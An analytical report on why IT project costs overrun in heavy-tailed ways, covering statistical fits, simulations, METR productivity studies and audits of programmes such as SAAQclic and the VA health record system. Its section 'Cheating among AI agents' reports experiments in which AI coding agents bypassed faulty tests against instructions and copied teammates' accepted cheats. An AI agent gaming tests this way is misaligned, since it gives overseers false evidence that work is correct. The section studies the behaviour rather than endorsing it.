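The lognormal in this comparison also fit the data poorly. Its parameters in the study (a log-mean of 0.56 and a σ of 0.72) imply that about 55% of the projects over budget should have cost more than twice their estimates, but only 26% did. Above a cut-off, a lognormal can approximate a power law arbitrarily closely if its σ is very large and its log-mean very negative. When the researchers refitted the lognormal to resampled data, the parameters moved in that direction, to an average log-mean of about −12. A lognormal free to take any parameters should therefore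 have fit almost as well as the power law, so the significant result in the power law's favor is weak evidence that it fits better than a lognormal.

There is a better argument against the lognormal in the same data. Of all the projects, 40% cost more than their estimates and 10.6% cost more than double. The only lognormal that matches both shares has a σ of about 0.7, and it predicts that about one project in the whole sample would cost more than ten times its estimate. The fitted power law predicts about 60, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the real tail beyond ten times is even heavier. In a lognormal, the estimated exponent rises with the threshold because the tail gets steadily thinner. In these data, it fell from 2.2 to 1.3 and then below 1 as the threshold rose. A single lognormal cannot describe these projects, although a mixture of a narrow one and a wide one might.

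In 2006, Todd Little reached a different conclusion from 106 projects at the software company Landmark Graphics. On average they took twice as long as estimated, and the worst overran by nearly 700%. Little concluded that the ratios of actual to estimated duration were lognormal. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Little studied schedule overruns, which have a thinner tail than cost overruns in the Oxford data as well. A sample of 106 also contains too few extreme cases to distinguish a lognormal distribution from a power law.

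The mean and median are not enough to distinguish a power law from a lognormal. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (2019), a blog post on a separate set of projects, reports a median ratio of actual to estimated completion time of exactly 1 and a mean of 1.81, almost the same as in the Oxford cost data. A lognormal with that median and mean would put about 26% of projects above twice the estimate, compared with 10.6% in the Oxford data.

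Some support for a heavier tail comes from outside the Oxford group. *The Fractal Nature of Cost Risk* (Smart, 2012) compared the normal and lognormal distributions with records of cost growth. Both understated the probability of extreme growth, and Smart, then at the US Missile Defense Agency, concluded that cost risk follows a power law. The study was not specifically about IT, but it makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from how the Oxford group collected its data.

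Nobody outside Flyvbjerg's group seems to have refitted the IT data. The economics index IDEAS lists seven papers that cite the 2022 study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, and none is an independent re-analysis. The group later tested Pareto and lognormal curves again on an enlarged database and preferred the Pareto. In their 2026 paper on modular projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that the heavy tails persisted across data sources, project sizes, durations and completion years. They also ask other researchers to replicate their work on modular projects with new data. Their reason, that nobody should fully accept a theory based on one dataset and one study, also applies to the power law.

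### Small jobs and large sums

If most of the extreme ratios came from jobs as small as the $1,500 workflow project, an organisation's ratios could have a very heavy tail even though it lost little money on those jobs.

That one project adds only 0.06 to the whole sample's mean ratio of 1.8. It matters more in the private sector, where it adds 0.16 to a mean of 1.4 and accounts for about two-thirds of the variance. More reassuringly, the most expensive third of the projects had the same kind of tail as the cheapest third. But the median estimate was only $0.7 million, so even the top third includes many projects that a large company would consider small.

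The costs in dollars are more concentrated than the ratios might suggest. The most expensive project, a private one, cost $8.7 billion, which is 15% of all spending in the sample and about 60% of private spending. The most expensive public project cost $4.4 billion. Both were in the "other" category, where the largest recorded estimate was $203 million. Unless their estimates are among the few that the researchers could not convert to dollars, the private project cost more than 40 times its estimate and the public one more than 20 times. By a rough calculation, the two would then account for about two-fifths of the sample's net overspend.

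The tail in this sample extends to cost overruns, but the evidence depends heavily on two records. A currency or decimal-point error in either would change the result considerably, so anyone who gets access to the data should check those two projects first.

Overruns should also have a heavier tail in money than in ratios because projects vary so much in size. Vazquez (2023), in *Emerge of scaling in project schedules*, found a similar difference for time. A measure of project delay had a heavy tail across projects, and dividing it by each project's duration raised the exponent by 1, making the tail much thinner. A different correction, based on lognormal delays in the individual activities, raised the exponent by 1.2. The exponent for relative overruns therefore cannot be used as the exponent for overruns in days or dollars.

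### Projects that never finished

The data don't include terminated projects. How including them would change the tail depends on when sponsors stop projects and how researchers count the stopped ones.

A project that stops before spending twice its budget does not affect the exponent, because the formula uses only projects above the threshold, but it does lower the share of projects in the tail. Adding 500 such projects to the sample would reduce that share from 10.6% to 9.6%.

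Projects that stop later are harder to handle. Suppose the sample also included 100 projects that sponsors cancelled after spending exactly three times the estimate. If the researchers recorded each one as a ratio of 3, the exponent would rise from 1.3 to 1.4 and the tail would look thinner, even though the sponsors had lost all that money. But finishing those projects would have cost more than three times the estimate. If the researchers recorded each ratio as "at least 3", the exponent would fall to about 1.2, assuming the cancelled projects were otherwise typical of those that got that far. They were probably worse than typical, so the true exponent would be even lower.

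The first method measures what organisations spend when they are free to cancel projects, and the second measures what it costs to finish every project they start. A sponsor who can and will cancel a failing project needs the first figure. The second figure is closer to the risk for a government that must have a working tax or benefits system whatever it costs.

The Landmark records have the same gap. Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021) describes 882 estimates for 121 Landmark projects, all completed, and calls these the only public data on how software schedules change during a project. It also describes a limit that affects any database with late estimates. A sensible estimate cannot be lower than the work already done, so if a team re-estimates halfway through, the final figure can be at most twice the new estimate, and the project cannot enter a tail that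 starts at a ratio of 2. Flyvbjerg and colleagues avoided this problem by using the estimate in the final business case.

### How much depends on the curve

A few projects account for most of the total overrun, which can be shown without fitting a curve. The total here is the sum of all 4,677 projects' overruns, each measured relative to the project's estimate, with underruns counted as negative. The 495 projects that cost more than double their estimates would account for about 60% of this total even if each of the 1,375 projects that cost between one and two times their estimates had cost exactly double, and every project under budget had finished exactly on budget. The real share must be higher, because many projects finished well under budget and few of the 1,375 can have come close to double. This bound weights small and large projects equally, but it would hold whether the tail was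 a power law, a lognormal or a mixture.

The infinite mean overrun depends entirely on the fitted power law. Flyvbjerg and colleagues estimated the exponent for thresholds from 1 to 45, and it fell below 1 for thresholds between 7.1 and 18.8. They concluded that IT projects have no finite mean overrun, arguing that only this part of the tail matters for whether a mean exists.

They are right that the many projects near budget cannot make an infinite mean finite. But whether the mean is finite depends on the far end of the tail, beyond any threshold, and their own estimates of the exponent rise back above 1 for projects costing more than 18.8 times the original estimate. By their reasoning, that range should decide the matter, and it points to a finite mean, but it contains very few projects. The fitted curve puts about 95 projects above 7.1 times the original estimate and 27 above 18.8 times,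 and the real numbers are probably only somewhat higher. An exponent near 1 has a standard error of about 0.1 with 95 projects and 0.2 with 27, so the data cannot reliably distinguish 0.9 from 1.1.

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, describe a common way to choose a threshold. Analysts look at roughly the top 1% to 5% of a sample for a range in which the exponent stays about the same. In the Oxford data, this would mean thresholds between about 3.6 and 12. The exponent crosses 1 inside that range, so two careful analysts using this method could reach opposite answers about whether the mean is infinite.

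The group's later estimates of the exponent are lower. In the abstract of their comparison of 23 project types, Flyvbjerg and colleagues put IT at or below 1. The 2026 paper on modular projects gives 0.97 for all the less modular types together, and about half of the projects in that group are IT projects. The 0.97 cannot apply to every over-budget project in the group, because about 67% of them would then have overrun by more than half, and the actual share was between 35% and 39%. It must describe a tail that starts at a larger overrun, so it too depends on the threshold.

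A more basic objection is that real costs are bounded, so the true mean must be finite. Chen and Wang accept this limit but argue that infinite-mean models are still useful because they often fit the available data better. Analysts can avoid an infinite mean by capping the loss, but the result may then depend on where they set the cap.

To show the size of that effect, the table gives the average ratio for projects that cost at least double their estimates, assuming no project can cost more than the cap.

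| Maximum possible ratio | Average with exponent 1.3 | Average with exponent 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 19.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.1 | 28.9 |
| No cap | 8.7 | Infinite |

Raising the cap from 100 to 10,000 adds less than a quarter to the average if the exponent is 1.3, and makes it two and a half times as large if the exponent is 0.9. Both averages are finite under any cap, but the second depends mainly on how bad the worst project could be, which can't be determined from a database of finished projects. Saying that the average "does not exist" is too strong for real projects, even if past averages are a poor guide to future ones.

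Chen and Wang recommend that analysts who cannot rule out an infinite mean use methods based on ranks instead of averages. Flyvbjerg and colleagues similarly ask researchers to report medians and quartiles, which stay meaningful whatever the exponent. Medians and quartiles don't describe the worst tenth of projects, so a useful record would also include the share of projects above fixed ratios such as 2, 5 and 10.

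## Simulations and experiments on how one problem spreads

A fitted curve describes how often large overruns happen but not why. One possible reason is that the problems in a project are connected, either because they share a cause or because trouble in one part spreads to others.

If the parts go wrong independently, a large project should be fairly predictable. Take a system of 300 components with equal estimates, and suppose that the cost of each has a standard deviation as large as its estimate. With independent errors, the overrun ratio of the whole project has a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 6%, because cheap components offset expensive ones. If the costs of any two components have a correlation ρ, the variance of the ratio is instead

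(1 − ρ)/300 + ρ

With a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation rises to 32%, and splitting the project into more components barely reduces it.

Connected errors can also make extreme results much more common. Suppose a project has 300 components, each with a 5% chance of serious trouble. If the chances are independent, an average of 15 components have serious trouble, and the probability that more than 40 do is less than one in a million. Now suppose that all serious trouble comes from a single wrong assumption about the old system's data. If 5% of projects make that assumption, and it affects every component, the average is still 15, but one project in 20 has serious trouble in all 300.

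Independence between components helps only if no single component can ruin the budget. If component costs follow a power law, the most expensive component accounts for most of the total, and the project's total cost has the same tail exponent as the component costs.

### A chain reaction among 300 components

In their 2022 study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues proposed that extreme overruns come from chain reactions between the parts of an IT system. They adapted a model of forest fires, in which lightning strikes one patch of a grid and the fire spreads to every neighbouring patch that has trees. Their simulation replaced the patches with software components:

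1. Create 300 components that cost one unit each. The researchers based this number on the investment banking division of a European bank, which used 273 applications.
2. Link the components at random. One component affects 75 others and another affects 25. A further 150 affect between one and five others each, and the remaining 148 affect none.
3. Pick one component at random and add an overrun of between 0.1 and 280 units, with every value equally likely.
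4. Give the same overrun to every component linked to the first, then to every component linked to those, until the chain runs out of links.
5. Add up the costs and divide by 300 to get the project's overrun ratio.

The researchers repeated this 5,000 times. The table shows how the ratio depends on the number of components affected and the cost of each.

| Components affected | Each costs 10 units | Each costs 100 units | Each costs 280 units |
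|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.93 |
| 26 (one and 25 dependents) | 1.8 | 9.6 | 25 |
| 76 (one and 75 dependents) | 3.3 | 26 | 72 |

A component that costs 100 units instead of 1 raises the project's total from 300 to 399, or 1.33 times the estimate. If 75 dependents have the same overrun, the total is 7,824, about 26 times the estimate. In 49% of runs, the problem starts in a component with no dependents, and the project then stays below twice its estimate however large that component's overrun is.

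The simulated ratios fitted a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5, close to the 1.3 in the real data, but the simulated fit applies only above a ratio of 28.7, whereas the real one starts at 2. Across refits to resampled runs, an average of 881 of the 5,000 runs (18%) were in the tail. The curve fitted to real projects puts only about 0.3% of them above 28.7, so the simulation produces far too many extreme ratios.

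Even above 28.7, the evidence for a power law is weak. The test gave a p-value of 0.07, which the researchers accepted because it was above 0.05. Clauset and colleagues, whose procedure they followed, recommend rejecting a power law at 0.1 or below. The exponent also had a standard deviation of 2.0 across resampled sets, so its similarity to the real one may be a coincidence.

Several assumptions make large overruns almost inevitable. The researchers set the largest component overrun at 280 because that was the largest ratio in their data, but that ratio was for a whole project. They had no evidence on the size of knock-on costs, and assumed for simplicity that every affected component has the same overrun as the first. If each of the 75 dependents in the example had only a tenth of the first component's overrun, the project's ratio would be 3.8, not 26.

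The number of links also affects how far a problem spreads. The 300 components have 450 links, so each affected component passes the problem to 1.5 others on average. A chain that survives its first few steps therefore tends to keep growing until few untouched components remain. By a rough calculation, about one chain in five grows this way and reaches at least a quarter of the system. If the average were well below one, nearly all chains would die out quickly. A power law would require chains of every size, which need an average close to one. According to self-organised criticality, the theory behind the forest-fire model, some systems drift towards that point by themselves. The researchers set the number of links by hand, so the simulation does not test whether IT systems drift in this way.

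Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism empirically, but they suggest that management action may do little to contain overruns, because a simulation with no management action gave results comparable to the real data. The match is not close enough to support this suggestion. A proper test would need cost records for each component and a map of the links between components, which the project database does not have.

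### Low bids, rework and dependent schedules

Overruns can also start when a sponsor chooses between competing estimates, before any work begins. Jørgensen (2013), in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, argued that low estimates are more likely to win approval, so projects overrun even if estimators as a group are unbiased. Jørgensen tested this with a statistical model and an experiment in which software professionals estimated and then completed a set of tasks. Both indicated that selection could explain much of the effort overrun. Field evidence was consistent with this but had other possible explanations.

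Selection explains ordinary overruns better than extreme ones. Suppose ten suppliers bid for a job that will cost $10 million, and their estimates follow a lognormal distribution with a median of $10 million and a σ of 0.3. The lowest bid would typically be about $6.3 million, so the job would cost about 1.6 times the bid. About 10% of such projects would cost more than double the winning bid, close to the 10.6% in the Oxford data. But only about one in 50,000 would cost more than four times the bid, whereas the curve fitted to the Oxford data gives about 4%. The median project in those data also finished on budget, which would be surprising if sponsors usually picked the lowest of many estimates.

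Selection can still make an existing tail worse. If each of the ten suppliers has a 1% chance of bidding a fifth of the true cost, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one will, and that supplier will probably win.

Another explanation is rework. Some finished work turns out to be wrong, and so do some of the corrections. If a share r of all work needs redoing each time, the total work is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

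A project that has to redo a quarter of all its work, including the rework itself, does 1.33 times the original amount. The total rises to 5 times if the share is 80%, and to 10 times if it is 90%. This can produce a true power law. If the share were equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the chance of the total exceeding x times the original work would be exactly 1/x, a tail exponent of 1. The extreme projects would be those where almost every fix creates a new fault.

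In *The distribution of project performance*, Butterfield and Yearworth used a model developed at the defence company Thales UK to simulate 200 projects with a rework loop. They varied the number of requirements, the number of staff, the team's suitability and the share of work done correctly, which averaged 75%. They compared each project's duration with an estimate based on average productivity in ten of the simulations. The median ratio of duration to estimate was 1.19, and the largest was 6.42.

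Butterfield and Yearworth could not rule out a power law, but their evidence for one was a roughly straight line on a logarithmic plot between ratios of 1 and 4. Many distributions look straight over so short a range. They also never let the share of correct work fall below 50%, so rework alone could at most double the total. The larger ratios must have had other causes. In an earlier version, they drew the quality values from uniform distributions instead of normal ones and found little sign of a power law. The result therefore depends on how much project quality varies, which they assumed rather than measured.

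Delays also build up when a task depends on several others. If five earlier tasks each have an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, the task that depends on them can start on time in only 59% of cases. But the delays in Vazquez's study had a much thinner tail when measured relative to each project's duration, so dependencies between tasks may explain long delays in long projects better than they explain large overrun ratios.

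In their comparison of 23 project types, Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest two further causes that they consider typical of IT, bespoke design and "think-fast" decision-making. They also review four older explanations that they say their data neither prove nor rule out: the immaturity of the technology, its intangibility, unclear goals and resistance from the people affected. The group's earlier public-sector figures are evidence against bespoke design as a cause, because standard software did worse in them.

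### Shared errors in judging what AI will save

Estimates for different tasks can be wrong for the same reason, for example if everyone on a project overrates a new tool. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found an error of this kind in a randomised trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task.

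The developers expected AI to cut their completion time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI. A manager who trusted the forecast would have allowed 76 hours for work that normally takes 100, and the developers would have needed 119, an overrun ratio of about 1.6. This is well short of the extreme tail, but the error would not average out over more tasks, and experience with the tools had hardly corrected it.

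The slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalysed the trial, assuming that results would vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. It put the probability of an average slowdown at 66% to 79% and found the trial compatible with both large speedups and large slowdowns. METR (2025) considered the developers' misjudgement a much more robust finding than the slowdown.

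Later results suggest a speedup. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for that reason. Pay was also lower, at $50 an hour instead of $150.

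Workers report much larger gains. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median worker reported being three times as fast, but the median estimate of how much AI had multiplied the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR suspects that people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

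If a sponsor cut a project's budget to a third because staff felt three times as fast, but they were actually 1.5 times as fast, the project would cost double its estimate. If the sponsor did this for every project, the projects would tend to overrun together.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) compares the time seven staff members actually spent on tasks with an AI model's estimates of how long those tasks would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

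According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a November 2026 METR report estimated that the AI developer Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

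METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) again used random assignment. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, using either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot did not measure the gain over working without AI.

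METR's results suggest that current tools probably speed up developers, but the size of the gain is still hard to measure. The evidence that people misjudge the gain is more limited. In May 2026, METR knew of only one study that had compared perceived and measured gains for the same people, the trial of 16 developers.

### Cheating among AI agents

Experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) suggest that when an organisation uses many AI agents, mistakes can spread between them rather than cancel out or be caught by other agents. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance, with a total of 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked.

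Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Agents had instructions not to write code to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test by breaking these rules.

In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams that could read one another's earlier submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. To find out why, Vaid planted the same cheat in different records and changed one feature at a time. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

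In another experiment, catching cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Some may have copied a rejected cheat because it still gave them code that passes the faulty test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network was set up to cheat and 64 to submit honest code. On one problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

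None of the agents cheated on the second problem. If the 44% and 2% figures combine both problems, the difference between the problems may explain part of the gap. The experiments that changed one feature at a time are therefore better evidence that agents copy cheats. The spread also depends on the model. All the networks used one OpenAI model, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

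These experiments are strong evidence that AI agents' errors can be correlated, but they do not establish a heavy tail. Vaid measured how many agents cheated but not what the cheating would cost. Also, 12 networks are too few to estimate how often almost every agent in a network would cheat.

### Which mechanisms could affect AI projects

The most relevant evidence from companies is about rework. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to compare companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, their programmers added 30% more lines of code, but the number of completed tasks did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

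*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a similar pattern in data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. By May 2026, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code submission had all grown several times faster than individual productivity. The figures do not establish that AI caused these increases. Both sources suggest that AI may increase rework, but neither measures whether projects went over budget. They also concern programmers using AI to write software, which is only part of the work of bringing AI into an organisation.

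Chain reactions between components are plausible in AI projects but untested. An insurer might use one AI model to read claims and rely on its output in the payment, fraud and customer service systems. The model would then resemble the component with 75 dependents, because a change in how it reads claims could force the insurer to rework all three systems. The cost might still be small if each system needed only a minor correction. The 2022 simulation assumes the size of that knock-on cost.

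Low bids could affect AI projects too, especially if suppliers are unsure how much work a model can do. Uncertainty makes estimates vary more, so the lowest bid falls further below the true cost. However, Jørgensen's experiment used ordinary software tasks, and none of the work described here on low bids, dependent schedules, bespoke design or hurried decisions tests these mechanisms in AI projects.

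Vaid's experiments apply most directly to organisations whose agents share code, notes or a common memory. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so it is not known how errors would spread among agents that handle claims or invoices. Even without shared records, copies of the same model may make the same mistake when given the same misleading input. Checking one copy with another therefore gives less protection than an independent check would.

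## Public audits and inquiries into IT programmes

Project databases record how far a project overran but not how the overrun grew. Public auditors and inquiry panels can read the contracts, minutes and test results, so their reports are better evidence of who decided what. Governments also publish routine ratings of their large projects, which give some idea of how ordinary ones perform.

### Routine ratings of government projects

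The UK's National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) oversees the government's most complex projects. NISTA (2026) listed 189 of them at the end of March 2026. It rated 29 green, 109 amber and 34 red, and exempted 17. Amber means success looks feasible but the project has significant problems, while red means success looks out of reach unless its major problems are fixed.

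Only 22 of the 189 projects are classed as IT projects, with an average whole-life cost of just under £2 billion, though many of the others have large digital parts. NISTA found no consistent difference in ratings between types of project. BCIS's *Most major infrastructure and construction projects require intervention to stay on track* (2026) reports that 10 of 68 infrastructure and construction projects (15%) were rated red, compared with 18% of the whole portfolio.

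These ratings cannot confirm or rule out a heavy tail, because a project heading for a 40% overrun and one heading for ten times its budget would both be rated red. Many ratings also come from the official responsible for the project, because NISTA substitutes its own only if it has supported or reviewed the project in the previous six months.

Of the 42 projects that left the portfolio during the year, 26 reported that they had met their objectives and seven closed early. The rest moved into another project or no longer met the criteria for inclusion. The abandonment rate among the 33 that finished or closed early was therefore about 21%. NISTA does not give the loss on each project.

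The share of red ratings rose to 18%, from the 15% that APM's *From transparency to transformation* reported for the previous year. NISTA attributes the rise mostly to healthier projects leaving the portfolio. In April 2026 the government cut the portfolio to about 80 projects and left departments to manage the others, so later ratings will not be comparable with earlier ones.

Australia rates its digital projects separately, and the results look better. Pollock (2026), in *DTA*, counts 103 projects under way at 43 agencies. Of those in the top two tiers, 60% had a confidence rating of medium-high or high. The Digital Transformation Agency's *How the Australian Government's digital projects are performing* reports that none had the lowest rating, and that the share of the budget in projects with one of the two lowest ratings fell from 25% to 6.5% in a year. The improvement could come from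 better management, new budgets and schedules, or troubled projects leaving the list.

The United States has no equivalent summary for all federal IT. In January 2025 GAO reported that the government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT and that projects too often fail, overrun or arrive late, but it did not quantify "too often". Part of the reason may be that nobody is collecting the figures. The White House budget office no longer carries out the legally required yearly reviews of agencies' IT portfolios, according to MeriTalk's *Weak Oversight Jeopardizes Federal IT Investments*, and several agencies had skipped their own.

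GAO publishes totals for some departments. The Department of Homeland Security plans to spend over $55 billion on its current major acquisitions, which is more than $11 billion above the original plans, according to GAO. The overrun is about 25%, close to the average in the first Oxford sample, but the portfolio includes ships and aircraft as well as IT. Such a total could come from 27 programmes that each grew by a quarter, or from two or three that doubled.

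Routine reports are consistent with the Oxford finding that the median public IT project finishes on budget, but they contain little about the worst projects. The evidence on those comes from inquiries into individual programmes.

### Two programmes with a usable baseline

In 2019 Birmingham City Council, the largest local authority in England, approved about £20 million to replace its finance and personnel software with an Oracle system. The council had planned to adopt Oracle's standard processes, but it then changed the software to fit its existing ways of working and added a custom tool for matching bank payments to accounts. In 2021 it raised the budget to about £39 million.

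The council's Oracle system went live in April 2022, sixteen months late. The bank-matching tool did not work properly, and the council could not produce reliable accounts. By 2024 the expected cost had passed £130 million, including the cost of reinstalling Oracle with fewer changes. The overrun ratio is at least 6.5 against the 2019 approval and about 3.3 against the 2021 budget. Grant Thornton, the council's external auditor, criticised the council for going live with known problems and for its staff's lack of Oracle expertise. Residents have borne most of the cost. The council in effect declared itself bankrupt in 2023, though a large bill for equal pay claims was a bigger cause than the software.

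The best-documented case is SAAQclic, an online portal for drivers in Quebec. It is part of CASA, a larger programme at the SAAQ, the public body that licenses drivers, registers vehicles and compensates accident victims. Judge Denis Gallant led a public inquiry that heard 129 witnesses. In 2017, the SAAQ hired LGS, part of the IBM group, and the software maker SAP to replace its old systems (Gallant, 2026, *Sommaire*).

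In 2017, the SAAQ's budget for developing the system was C$375 million. It had spent C$620 million when development stopped, about 1.7 times the budget. That figure excludes two later stages that the SAAQ cancelled. Building them at their estimated cost would have raised the total to C$700 million, about 1.9 times the budget.

The Vérificateur général du Québec (2025), the province's auditor, found that the cost, including ten years of operation, would rise from C$638 million to at least C$1.1 billion. The SAAQ's *État d'évolution des coûts du développement et de l'exploitation* (2026) gives C$1,074 million, compared with the auditor's C$1,140 million. The SAAQ and the auditor disagree mainly on how much of the support contracts signed in 2024 the SAAQ will use. The cost is 1.7 times the initial C$638 million by the SAAQ's figure and 1.8 times by the auditor's, so the disagreement hardly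 matters.

The choice of baseline matters much more. In 2014 and 2015, when the SAAQ was deciding what type of software to buy, it estimated the development cost at C$269 million. In 2020 it reset the budget to C$682 million. The programme's C$620 million cost is 2.3 times the early estimate and 1.7 times the 2017 budget, but 9% below the reset budget.

Most of the trouble came from the stage that covered driver licensing and vehicle registration. The stage for the SAAQ's administrative systems needed few changes to SAP's software and finished roughly on budget, but licensing and registration needed a great many because the SAAQ's rules were complex and mostly undocumented. The suppliers had expected the licensing and registration stage to take 880,000 hours of work, but in autumn 2018 IBM specialists estimated nearly 2 million. The SAAQ then added the systems for policing heavy vehicles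 to the same stage, without inviting other bids. By mid-2020 the estimated cost of outside services for the stage had risen from C$101 million to at least C$400 million.

The settlement of September 2020 probably did the most to let the loss grow. The SAAQ and its suppliers had disagreed about who should pay for the extra work. The SAAQ accepted C$231 million of the cost, and the suppliers gave up C$68 million in fees. Gallant concluded that the managers' main aim was to complete the programme whatever it cost. By the SAAQ's own estimates, the programme would no longer bring any financial benefit, but the managers did not seriously consider reducing its scope.

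After the settlement, the SAAQ measured progress against the new budget and schedule. It paid for much of the extra development with money that the contract had set aside for later maintenance, so the contract's value stayed at C$458 million. In November 2022 it raised the value by 9.97%, just under the 10% that would have required it to publish the increase. Two months later, its staff prepared a document for the transport minister that gave the programme's cost as C$458 million, although they knew it was C$682 million.

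By then the tests were finding more faults than the developers could fix. Some people on the programme proposed postponing the launch by eight weeks to four months, but the board chose six weeks. The SAAQ closed most of its services for nearly three weeks and opened the new system to everyone on 20 February 2023, three years after the original date. The system was slow or unavailable, and long queues formed at service centres. Police officers could not look up records and wrongly arrested and detained some people as a result.

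The SAAQ spent C$41 million on the immediate crisis and later conceded, in its *Rapport de la Vérificatrice générale du Québec* (2025), that it should have delayed the launch. Two years later, services cost more and took 20% longer than under the old system, according to The Canadian Press' *Service slower, more costly after IT overhaul at Quebec auto insurance board* (2025). The SAAQ is considering higher fees, so drivers who face delays may also pay for the overrun. The Quebec government has said it is considering legal action against the people and companies involved, paNOW reports.

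### Three programmes where the ratio misleads

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for more than 9 million veterans. In 2017 it began its fourth attempt to replace its health record system, after abandoning the first three. In 2018 it signed a $10 billion contract with Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022.

*VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026), GAO testimony to Congress, describes the rollout of VA's electronic health record system. VA installed the system at its first hospital in October 2020, paused in 2021 to fix problems, and added four more sites in 2022. In April 2023 it stopped installations again, except at a hospital it shares with the Defense Department, because veterans and clinicians reported that the system was not meeting expectations. By March 2025 VA had committed $13.84 billion and had the system running at six of about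 170 sites. Much of that money went on equipment and preparation for other sites, so the total can't be used to calculate a cost per hospital.

The estimates for the whole programme cover different things:

| Date | Source of the estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early plan | VA | $16.1 billion | Ten-year programme |
| 2022 | Institute for Defense Analyses | $49.8 billion | $32.7 billion for 13 years of installation, $17.1 billion for 15 years of operation |
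| September 2026 | VA | About $48 billion | $37 billion for installation to 2031, $11 billion for operation |
| November 2026 | VA | $56.5 billion | Auditors have not been able to check it |

The September figures come from Will's *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract* (2026), and the November figure comes from Oliverio's *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B* (2026). The lowest estimate appears in Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog*, which also reports that Harris considered the figure near $50 billion more realistic. Washington Technology's *VA needs updated cost estimate and rollout schedule for EHR, watchdog says* (2025) describes $16 billion as a revised value for the contract. That figure is more likely the estimate for the programme, because the contract's ceiling was about $10 billion until VA raised it to $27 billion in August 2026.

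If the $16.1 billion was meant to cover installation, the expected overrun ratio is about 2.3. Dividing the November total by $16.1 billion gives 3.5, but part of that increase comes from counting more years of operation. The ratio also leaves out the three abandoned attempts because each new attempt started with a new baseline.

VA is speeding up the installation of its electronic health record system but has not given GAO an updated, independent cost estimate. It installed the system at 13 sites in 2026, according to GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*. It must average 30 sites a year to reach about 170 by 2031. Federal taxpayers have borne the cost so far. In 2022 Oracle's Mike Sicilia told senators that the company would absorb the cost of "performance or workflow" problems above the original ceiling. Several members of Congress regard the new ceiling as a breach of that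 promise.

The system has also burdened clinicians and patients in ways that are harder to measure. Legis1 reports that 58 of 71 users whom GAO interviewed in 2023 and 2024 thought the system had increased risks to patients. GAO did not choose the users at random, so the share may not hold for all staff. Verma (2025), an Oracle executive, testified that the system had met its uptime target in 25 of 29 months, but a system can be available all day and still be hard to use safely.

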